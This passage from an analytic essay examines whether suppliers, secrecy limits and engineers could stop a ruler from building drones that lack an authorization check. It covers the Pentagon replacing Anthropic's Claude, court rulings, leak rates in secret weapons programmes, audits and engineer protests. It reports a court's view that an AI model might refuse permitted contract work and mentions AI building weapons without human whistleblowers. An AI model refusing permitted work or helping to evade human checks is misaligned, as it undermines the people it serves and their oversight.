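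Replacing Claude took time after Hegseth's announcement. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief expected to need more than a month just to begin, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American explained that technicians would have to remove Claude from each system piece by piece, and that its replacement would need security approval before it handled classified data. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude, reportedly even in strikes on Iran the day after the announcement.

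By 31 August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Ten days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified AI work had moved off Anthropic. He said the work on Maven, the Palantir system that analyses intelligence and helps plan operations, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a Korean news story (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). That was about seven months after the ban and some weeks later than planned.

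Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude. Both men had an interest in saying so. But even if the new models were somewhat worse, the Pentagon was never without a model, because it kept the old one until the new one worked, and Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. Seven months would have been a useful delay if the Pentagon had had to do without a model in the meantime.

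### What the courts could protect

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its opinions and denied it a fair hearing. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

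On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to it. At the start of December, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, and one of the two designations was still in force.

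Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its restrictions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The courts can protect a company from being ruined for refusing, which may encourage others to refuse, but they can't stop the government from getting what it wants elsewhere.

Supporters of the designation think it is dangerous to let a supplier refuse at all. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute argues that the military can't base its plans on a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. That worry is fair in a war, but it is also an argument for removing suppliers' power to refuse, no matter who rules. Michael concluded that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without a dispute. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu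 (2026) want armies to design their systems so that any model can be replaced. The next company to refuse may therefore take less than seven months to replace.

The dispute is an imperfect test, because the Pentagon was asking for lawful uses and no coup was under way. OpenAI or Google might well refuse a ruler who announced a coup. But a determined ruler would ask for "all lawful uses" as the Pentagon did, long before the crisis.

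Anthropic also kept some bargaining power where it had something rivals lacked. In April, while one of the Pentagon's designations was still in force, White House officials discussed Anthropic's new Mythos model with Amodei, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking the company, which can't withdraw it or see how it is used. A licence may forbid military work, but it is only a contract. In 2024 researchers with ties to the Chinese army described a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence banned such uses at the time. The best downloadable models usually trail the best closed ones, and a ruler who never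 got a newer model would fall further behind each year, but last year's model may be good enough for a ruler who needs it for only one rebuild.

### When a refusal binds

Suppose a ruler could buy from any of four companies, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. With a hundred motor sellers, each with a 99 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all refuse is about 37 per cent. Suppliers are therefore much more likely to all refuse when there are few of them, or when something makes them refuse together, such as a law or an export ban.

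Stocks matter just as much. If finding a new supplier takes *T* months and the ruler has *S* months of stock, the refusal adds at most *T* − *S* months to the build time, and nothing if *S* is larger. Skydio had few spare batteries and was short of them for about half a year. The Pentagon kept Claude until its replacement was ready, so its *S* was as long as its *T*.

| What the ruler needs | Suppliers | Can the ruler store it? | Who could stop most of the supply? |
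|---|---|---|---|
| Motors, batteries, simple cameras | Many, mostly Chinese | Yes | The Chinese government, though small orders would slip through |
| Chips for large AI models | Very few | Yes, for years | The American, Dutch and Taiwanese governments, with some smuggling |
| Satellite links | Very few | No | SpaceX or the American government |
| AI model run by its maker | Several | No | The makers, if they all agreed |
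| AI model on the ruler's own computers | Several | Yes | Nobody, once the ruler has a copy |

A supplier also has to be beyond the ruler's power to punish. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic with both a blacklist and compulsion because the company is American. He couldn't have used the Defense Production Act on a firm in Shenzhen. Similarly, an American AI company can refuse the ruler of a small country at little risk. But foreign suppliers answer to their own governments, which may prefer the ruler to the opposition.

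If a ruler's drones needed a foreign satellite service that had no substitute, a provider willing to switch it off could probably restrain the ruler. The ruler can avoid that dependence by choosing a simpler drone, with common motors, a hobbyist's computer and a radio link that works within one city.

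## Can a parallel weapons programme be kept secret?

A ruler who has the money, the parts and a willing factory still has to finish before opponents can stop the work. The discovery time, *D*, determines how much of the build time opponents have to act. The best evidence about *D* comes from governments that hid weapons programmes from enemies, allies or their own legislators. The staff and cost figures below are commonly quoted, but some are rough.

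| Programme | Start | People and money | Time until outsiders learned | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US atomic bomb) | August 1942, when the Army took over | About 130,000 people at the peak; $2 billion | Soviet spies: almost none. Leaders of the House: 18 months. Public: 3 years | Spies; an official briefing; the bombing of Hiroshima |
| Biopreparat (Soviet germ weapons) | 1973 | More than 30,000 people; perhaps $1 billion a year for the whole Soviet effort | British intelligence: 16 years. Public: about 19 years | A defector |
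| Iraq's nuclear programme | About 1982 | 7,000 people or more; estimates run from $1 billion to $10 billion | 9 years | Defeat in war, a defector and UN inspections |
| South Africa's nuclear devices | 1974 | About 300 people at the bomb plant by the end; under 800 million rand | Test site: 3 years. Finished bombs: 19 years | A Soviet satellite; the president's announcement |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | Construction from about 2000 | No reliable public figures | 2 years | An exile group |

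### What exposed them

The managers of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress as well as from Germany. Congress funded it without knowing its purpose until February 1944, when Secretary of War Henry Stimson told three House leaders. He told four senators that June. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about one of the plants in 1943 but dropped the matter at Stimson's request. He got a full briefing only in April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

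The Soviet government was following the American atomic bomb project while most American legislators had never heard of it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and from 1944 Klaus Fuchs was passing secrets to Soviet intelligence from inside the Los Alamos laboratory.

A year after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a weapons programme disguised as a civilian network of drug and vaccine institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. American analysts suspected a leak, but they learned little about Biopreparat from the accident because it was a separate organisation. They learned its scale after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its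 institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989.

Iraq began enriching uranium in secret after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. International inspectors regularly visited the main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, and reported nothing wrong, because their job was to check the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi defector described calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for separating uranium, which Western analysts had thought obsolete. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the machines away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

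Inspectors who visited only the depots of a checked arsenal would miss a factory making other drones in the same way.

Preparations for a nuclear test first exposed South Africa's weapons programme. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and South Africa abandoned the site under foreign pressure. It then built six bombs near Pretoria. Foreign agencies suspected that it had done so, but South Africa admitted it only in March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had made the bombs and taken them apart.

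An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz plant at a press conference in Washington in August 2002, though American intelligence probably knew of it already. Construction had been under way for about two years. But Iran had started work on enrichment in the mid-1980s, so discovery took about 17 years if measured from then.

The public first got reliable information about these five programmes after roughly 2, 3, 3, 9 and 19 years. The median, three years, would be early enough to stop a country from designing a new fighter but far too late to stop a drone factory that needs eight months.

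### How often do insiders talk?

Five cases are a small sample, and a biased one because it excludes programmes that were never discovered. A few researchers have tried to count more systematically.

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang sorts the states that have pursued nuclear weapons by strategy. He finds that only South Africa succeeded among those that relied mainly on hiding. That is encouraging for detecting secret programmes, but discovery was not the only reason the others failed, and all of them had to keep their secret for years.

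The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated how readily insiders talk in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He used three secrets that came out: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee study that left Black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He calculated a leak rate per person from the number of people involved and the years before exposure. His lowest estimate was about 4 in a million a year. At that rate, a secret shared by 2,500 people has a one-in-twenty chance of coming out within five years.

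If Biopreparat's staff averaged 15,000 over 16 years, Pasechnik's defection was one decisive leak in 240,000 person-years. That is also about a 4 in a million chance per person per year.

The toy model of the rebuild uses a leak rate of 1 in 5,000 per helper each month, about 600 times Grimes's lowest rate. With his rate, the 500-person programme's chance of a timely leak falls from 70 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. The true rate for a democracy is probably somewhere in between. Soviet scientists could seldom travel, and a person has more reason to talk about a plot against parliament than about a careless laboratory. But the range is so wide that opponents shouldn't count on a whistleblower.

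A leak exposes a secret programme only if it reaches someone who will act on it. Security officers on the Manhattan Project dealt with more than 1,500 cases of loose talk and other leaks, but most workers didn't know what they were making, newspapers had agreed to keep quiet, and nobody in Congress forced the matter into the open.

### Eight members of Congress

American law still allows a programme that very few legislators know about. Special access programmes have tighter controls than ordinary classified work. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) requires the defence secretary or deputy secretary to approve each new one and limits access to the minimum number of people. The committee that oversees these programmes has 20 members, all executive-branch officials or officers.

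The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* forbids the Pentagon to start such a programme until it has notified the defence committees of Congress and 30 days have passed. It also required yearly reports on each programme's cost and milestones, but that requirement ended in 2021, according to a note in the code.

How much legislators are told about a programme depends on its kind (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). The Pentagon can admit that an "acknowledged" programme exists. The existence of an "unacknowledged" one is secret, though the Pentagon must still report it to Congress. Only eight of the 535 members of Congress may know about a "waived" programme, the most sensitive kind. These are the chair and the senior minority member of each of four committees. A U.S. Air Force directive (2017) describes a slightly larger group that includes staff directors and the leaders of the intelligence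 committees.

Eight is close to the number of people Stimson briefed in 1944. Half of the eight normally belong to the president's party, and none can discuss the programme with colleagues who lack access. On paper, the waiver lets the secretary leave information out of reports but doesn't cancel the 30-day notice. A ruler who obeyed the law would therefore have to tell somebody in Congress before starting, which would make *D* zero for those few people. But a notice about "a new family of drones" need not mention what their software leaves out.

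An engineer who wanted to give Congress that detail would also need permission. Pentagon policy forbids contractors to give any member of Congress material from these programmes without approval from the office that runs them. A 2010 Air Force rule, which the Federation of American Scientists published, extended the ban to the service's own employees. Forethought wants Congress to change the law so that national security whistleblowers can talk to legislators.

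### What the auditors could not trace

Auditors might notice a secret programme's money or weapons even if nobody talks. On 16 November 2026 the Pentagon failed its annual audit for the ninth year in a row. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026) reports that 14 of its 25 separately audited parts passed, holding 56 per cent of its assets. In its own account, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), the Pentagon already counts some opinions that auditors are not due to give until January and February. Two of those, on military intelligence agencies, will appear only in classified reports.

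Failing the audit means that the department couldn't give auditors enough reliable evidence to judge its accounts, not that the money has vanished. The fullest public explanation is the Department of War Inspector General's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), which covers the previous year and uses the Pentagon's new secondary name. The department reported $4.7 trillion in assets, but its records often didn't reliably show where they were, what condition they were in or what they were worth. It had trouble accounting for spare parts and for government property held by contractors, and it had never entered some assets of the F-35 fighter programme in its property system.

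Some errors add equipment that does not exist. Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026) describes clerks who typed the letter O instead of a zero in serial numbers, which made the Army appear to own more trucks than it did. A ruler's hidden drones would instead resemble the F-35 assets, which are real but missing from the records.

Khan (2026), a director at Congress's audit office, told Congress in *DOD Financial Management* that the parts of the Pentagon whose accounts auditors could not judge in 2025 held at least 43 per cent of its assets and 64 per cent of its budgetary resources. Khan also worried about the Pentagon's plan to pass its audit by 2028, which is to gather evidence for its largest balances and put off repairing key financial controls for at least two years. The Pentagon might therefore get a clean audit opinion while remaining bad at noticing small irregularities.

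The force of 10,000 cheap drones costed earlier would be small by this standard. Its $200 million cost is 0.02 per cent of a trillion-dollar budget, so auditors looking for errors large enough to distort the accounts might overlook it. It would be much harder to overlook in the army with a $5 billion budget.

An auditor with perfect records can confirm that the ministry bought 3,000 drones, paid the right price and stores them where it says it does. But those records don't show whether the drones require signed authorization, so somebody also has to examine the software.

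### Foreign spies may know and keep quiet

Foreign intelligence agencies can investigate a programme without the ruler's paperwork by photographing factories and test ranges from space, intercepting messages, tracking purchases of parts and recruiting insiders. In several of the cases above, another government knew about the programme long before the country's own public did.

But an intelligence agency works for its own government, which may have reasons to stay silent. Publishing a secret can expose the spy who supplied it. The foreign government may also like the ruler, need a military base in the country, or prefer to use what it knows in private bargaining. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States raised Biopreparat privately with Mikhail Gorbachev and said little in public, partly because they wanted his reforms to succeed. Western agencies watched Iran's second enrichment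 plant, at Fordow, for some time before the American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009.

Governments sometimes warn the public about what they have found, as the United States did for weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but many people doubted that warning. A warning about a ruler's drones would meet at least as much doubt in the ruler's own country, especially if it came from a rival country that the ruler could accuse of spreading propaganda. Satellite images also can't show what software the drones run, even if they show how many crates are outside the factory.

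### Are drones easier to hide than an enrichment plant?

A parallel programme could almost certainly be kept secret if it made only a small number of weapons. The underground halls of the enrichment plant at Natanz had room for about 50,000 centrifuges. An enrichment plant also needs specialised equipment that foreign agencies watch for, and it leaves traces of uranium that inspectors can find years later. A workshop that assembles drones from commercial parts has nothing comparable to give it away, and in a country with many such workshops, one more would not surprise anyone.

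A large programme is harder to keep secret. Newspapers were reporting on Russia's planned drone plant at Yelabuga in February 2023, about three months after the deal with Iran and two months before the first deliveries. Russia had little reason to hide the plant from its own public, but it would have had trouble hiding such a large complex from anyone.

Operation Spiderweb is the most striking evidence for secrecy on a small scale. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russia's long-range bombers with FPV drones. Preparation took more than a year and a half, according to the SBU's *June 1, 2025*. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that Ukrainian agents smuggled about 150 small drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia, and hid the drones in wooden cabins on the backs of lorries. The drivers didn't know what they were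 carrying. Forces News, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that a couple named Tymofeyev bought the vehicles, hired the drivers and planned the routes from inside Russia.

On the day of the attack, the cabins opened by remote control near the bases and 117 drones took off. One of the bases, Belaya in eastern Siberia, is 2,700 miles from Ukraine. The SBU lists four airfields, while Janes' *Activity analysis* counts five targets. The fifth is the Ukrainka base, and the explosives meant for it went off on the way there.

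The damage is less certain. The SBU says on its website that the drones destroyed 41 aircraft and puts total losses at more than $7 billion, but The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's SBU releases new footage of Operation Spiderweb, teases new surprises* reports that the agency said 41 were damaged. The Moscow Times' *What We Know About Ukraine's Drone Attacks in Russia* (2025) said on the day of the attack that nobody could check such claims independently. American officials soon estimated that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Even that was a serious loss because Russia no longer builds some of the types involved.

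Russian intelligence missed the smuggling, the purchase of the lorries, the hiring of the drivers and the journeys to the bases, even though Russia was at war and watches its residents closely. The SBU says its people prepared the lorries in Chelyabinsk, near an office of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. For the FSB, *D* was longer than the 18 months the operation took.

A ruler would have one advantage over Ukraine, because the domestic security service would normally be on the ruler's side. In other respects the task would be harder. The 3,000 drones in the invented country are 20 times as many as Ukraine smuggled, and they have to form a lasting force instead of making one attack. Ukraine's pilots could practise at home, where drones are common. The Ukrainians who knew the plan also wanted it to work, while a ruler's helpers would be keeping the secret from their own neighbours.

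### Practice gives more away than assembly

South Africa's nuclear test site exposed its weapons programme within three years, while the bomb plant stayed hidden until the government announced it. Drones don't need a test shaft in the desert, but their developers still need somewhere to fly them, find faults and train crews. The force costed earlier has 500 crews of five, so 2,500 people would take part in exercises that others could see and hear.

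From the ground, a drone without an authorization check looks just like one with it. The crews are most likely to notice the difference. If they trained on the old model, they know that an exercise stops until three signatures arrive, and they will see that exercises with the new model never stop. Training therefore spreads the secret from a few programmers to many soldiers. The ruler could limit this spread by involving fewer people, and Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could develop weapons without any human workers who might blow the whistle.

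### A rebuild that everyone can see

The ruler may not want to hide the drones. In April 2016 Vladimir Putin announced on television that he was creating a National Guard, mainly from interior ministry troops, to fight terrorism and organised crime. It has several hundred thousand members and answers directly to the president, and its first commander was Putin's former chief bodyguard. Its members, unlike drones, can still refuse orders, but its creation shows that a ruler can reorganise security forces in public if the stated purpose sounds ordinary.

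A ministry could present new drones as an upgrade with better batteries and a longer range, without mentioning that they lack the authorization check. If a legislator asks how the drones accept orders, the ministry can reply, often truthfully, that the answer is classified because an enemy could exploit it.

The ministry might even admit changing the authorization check, and many legislators might vote for it as "faster authorization". Forethought argues that takeovers typically need secrecy because too many people would otherwise object. That seems true of the ruler's intention to seize power, but much less true of buying the weapons, which people may support for other reasons.

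In an open rebuild, *D* depends mostly on whether anyone outside the ministry is allowed to examine a drone. An engineer could do this simply by taking one of the first drones off the line, leaving out the explosive, sending it an order with no signatures and seeing whether it arms. If parliament's inspectors could run this test when the first drones arrive in month 2 of an eight-month programme, they would have six months left, whereas waiting until the ruler used the drones would leave them none.

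## Would the engineers refuse?

A ruler who has the parts still needs people to turn them into weapons. Defenders of the authorization check can reply that automation only moves the power to refuse from the soldiers who would have fired to the engineers who build the machine.

### Thirty people who would have to know

The ruler of the invented country already has a factory and a working design, and wants 3,000 drones without the authorization check. These are guesses at how many people it would take to build them.

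| Job | People | Would they know the check is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and control software | 10 | Yes, since they take it out |
| Testing | 20 | Yes, as soon as a drone arms without signatures |
| Production | 30 | Probably not |
| Maintenance | 60 | Perhaps, after some months |

The production figure assumes ten hours of work on each drone, spread over seven months. The maintenance figure scales down the earlier estimate of 200 technicians for a stock of 10,000. The two figures add up to 120 people, about a quarter of the 500 helpers in the model of the race.

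Most of the 120 people could work for months without having to decide whether to refuse. A production worker fits the same circuit board into the same frame whatever software it will run. Only the programmers and testers, about 30 people, have to know that the authorization check is missing, and even they may believe the ministry when it says the signature module was too heavy.

### Google's engineers in 2018 and 2026

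Project Maven is the usual example of engineers stopping military work. It was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google was helping to build it. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against it, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, which ran out the following March. The company also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

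The protest changed Google's behaviour, but the Pentagon kept Maven. Google kept working for the remaining nine months of its contract, and Palantir took over much of the project. Heather Roff, the main author of the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, told WBUR in 2026 that NATO had just adopted the system too.

Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract says that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that experts think this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, thinks Google would even have to remove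 technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use.

In February, while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms, employees of Google and OpenAI started a joint letter asking their leaders to refuse them too. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, the day OpenAI announced its own deal. The total later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed a contract for such work within days.

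About 1,000 people eventually signed that letter, roughly half a per cent of Google's workforce. Between 3 and 4 per cent had signed the Maven petition, when the workforce was much smaller. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes staff harder to organise. She added that layoffs had weakened their bargaining position. Google could also point to rivals that had already accepted similar terms.

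Several people resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI, left in March and named "lethal autonomy without human authorization" as one of her reasons, Oreskovic (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had no plans to replace her, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski quits over Department of Defense deal* (2026). The research scientist Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October, but Google kept its contract.

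OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Customers were also boycotting ChatGPT at the time, so staff pressure alone doesn't explain the concession.

### What researchers say they would do

Surveys suggest much more resistance than this. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey in autumn 2019. Each respondent was asked about two of three military uses, so at most about 350 answered on lethal autonomous weapons. Of those, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons. The figure was 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for military logistics.

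The survey also asked what respondents would do if their own organisation began working on autonomous weapons. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they would speak out in the media or online. Among those who opposed the work, fewer than 1 per cent said they would do nothing.

A second survey found less opposition. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, asked 160 AI professionals in American industry about working on projects funded by the Pentagon. Thirty-eight per cent were positive, 39 per cent neutral and 24 per cent negative. The sample is small compared with the several thousand people invited by CSET, the Georgetown research centre that ran the survey. The survey also didn't ask specifically about autonomous weapons. The two results are consistent if many engineers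 will work for an army but won't build machines that choose whom to kill.

A ruler's defence ministry would describe the drones as national defence and recruit from arms companies, whose staff have already decided that they don't mind making weapons. Some even come from AI research. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia point out in *The implicated scientist* (2026) that the chief scientist of Helsing, a German maker of armed drones, used to help run Facebook's AI research laboratory.

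Suppose, though, that 31 per cent of the engineers the ruler approaches do refuse. To fill 30 posts, the ruler has to ask about 43 people. The work goes ahead without the 13 who refuse, but they now know that somebody wants drones without the check, and they are outside the programme. If each has a 25 per cent chance of telling someone who can act, the chance that at least one does is about 98 per cent. If prison sentences and fear cut each person's chance to 2 per cent, the chance that at least one does is 23 per cent.

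The ruler can lower these figures by describing the job vaguely until a candidate has signed up, and by approaching loyal engineers first. The survey respondents also risked nothing by saying they would refuse, and they were more likely to work in universities than the people who didn't reply. Very few Google employees publicly resigned over the Pentagon deal in 2026, even though none of them faced prison. That deal was a less clear case than the one in the survey, though, because Google was selling a general-purpose model.

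### The one who left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He left in December, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

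Four decades later, Rotblat wrote about the scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project. Some were curious whether the bomb would work. Others believed it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and still others worried about their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let somebody else decide how to use the bomb.

A few Manhattan Project scientists objected once the work was nearly over. Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the project, collected about 70 signatures in Chicago for a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first rejected published terms of surrender. The petition is dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first test. It didn't reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima, and by then the army no longer needed the signatories' help.

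The American scientists were free to leave. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's police arrested the nuclear chemist Hussain al-Shahristani in 1979, and he refused to work on a bomb. They tortured him, and he stayed in prison until he escaped in 1991. His colleague Jafar Dhia Jafar spoke up for him and spent about 20 months in detention, then agreed to lead the secret enrichment programme.

The Soviet Union used rewards as well as threats. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa left its bomb project after a quarrel with Lavrenti Beria, the police chief in charge, and lost his institute as a result. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949 without him. Andrei Sakharov, who later became a famous dissident, willingly helped design their hydrogen bomb because he believed at the time that the world was safer if both sides had the weapon. The state also gave its weapons scientists privileges that few other citizens had.

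These are all nuclear programmes, where a government could usually say that an enemy was building the same thing. A drone without an authorization check is harder to defend that way. But an army that finds signatures too slow in wartime can make a patriotic case against them, and many engineers would accept it.

### How an engineer's refusal differs from a soldier's

Timing is probably the biggest difference between soldiers and engineers who refuse. When South Korean commanders held back in December 2024, martial law lasted only about six hours, so the president had no time to replace them. A ruler with more time can replace soldiers too. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities arrested him, and about two weeks later his army went in under another commander. An engineer who resigns in the second month of an eight-month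 rebuild leaves the ruler six months to hire a successor.

An engineer also decides far away from any victim. A soldier can see the crowd, but an engineer has to imagine the harm, and the ruler will be offering a more comfortable story. Distance doesn't rule out refusal, though. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently, and she eventually objected.

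Many engineers won't know enough to object. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many staff didn't know about the Pentagon deal because Google never clearly told them. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he had campaigned against the deal for months and still learned of it from a Signal group at 11:45 one night. Academics can be even further removed from the purpose of their work. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue that the label "basic research" gives scientists moral cover while the Pentagon uses its grants to steer them towards its own goals.

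Engineers who see only one part of a weapon may not know there is anything to refuse. Someone who improves a program for recognising vehicles can't tell from the code whether the finished drone will require authorization signatures. The small team that removes the signature check can tell.

Some engineers, however, are very hard to replace. Google once paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Turner based his campaign on such engineers. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he expected Google to accept the loss of 100 ordinary research engineers but thought that losing ten stars, or even one, might stop the deal. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic,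 but Turner doubts that he ever threatened to leave over Google's own contract. Dean left in August, after Google had signed, and no public evidence connects his departure to the deal.

Nobody has really tested what an ultimatum from a star engineer would do. It might well work at a company that depends on having the best model. But the ruler in the example doesn't need an engineer of Shazeer's caliber to remove the signature requirement from existing software. The scarcity of such engineers would protect the public mainly if the ruler wanted something new, such as drones that can reliably tell demonstrators from police.

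Engineers have been better at leaking than at refusing. The public learned of Google's part in Maven in March 2018, after an argument among its employees reached journalists. Eight years later, news of the likely Gemini deal leaked before Google signed it, early enough for hundreds of people to protest. An engineer who leaks could give parliament months of warning before a coup, while a soldier who leaks on the day gives it a few hours. A government can limit such leaks, as the managers of the Manhattan Project did.

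Working slowly is safer for an engineer than resigning, because deliberate delay is hard for managers, and later historians, to prove. After Hiroshima, British officers secretly recorded captured German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed to build a bomb because they hadn't really wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, said he didn't believe it, and most historians side with Hahn. Delay works best when managers can't judge how long a task should take, as with the first atomic bomb. A ministry that asks a programmer to remove one module from a drone's software will expect the work within weeks, and can assign someone else if it takes much longer.

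### Making it easier to say no

If leaking is the most effective way for engineers to resist, protecting those who leak should matter most. American law forbids defence contractors to punish employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. But it has exceptions for intelligence work and doesn't let people disclose classified material freely. Leaving out an authorization check also might not count as wrongdoing unless a law requires the check. Employers can also use contracts to discourage criticism. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she isn't allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life.

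There is decent evidence that rewards can encourage employees to report fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in industries without such rewards. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The government also offers these rewards because it wants to catch people who cheat it. A ruler who orders drones without the authorization check isn't being cheated, so a legislature would have to offer the reward for exposing the executive.

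Professional codes of ethics seem to have little effect on their own. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 168 software developers and students a set of ethical dilemmas, and showed some of them the code of ethics of the main American computing society first. Seeing the code made no significant difference to their answers. Programmers generally don't need a licence to work, so they can't lose one for ignoring the code.

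A profession can block an act by refusing to take part when the law requires one of its members to be involved. In February 2006 a federal judge told California that it could execute Michael Morales by its usual injections only if an anaesthetist made sure he was unconscious. Two anaesthetists agreed, then withdrew on ethical grounds hours before the execution. The state called it off and has not executed anyone since, though long legal battles and later a governor's moratorium are also responsible. Other doctors had the skills to replace the two anaesthetists, but the state couldn't readily find any who were willing. Engineers have no comparable power while the ministry is free to accept a drone that no independent engineer has approved.

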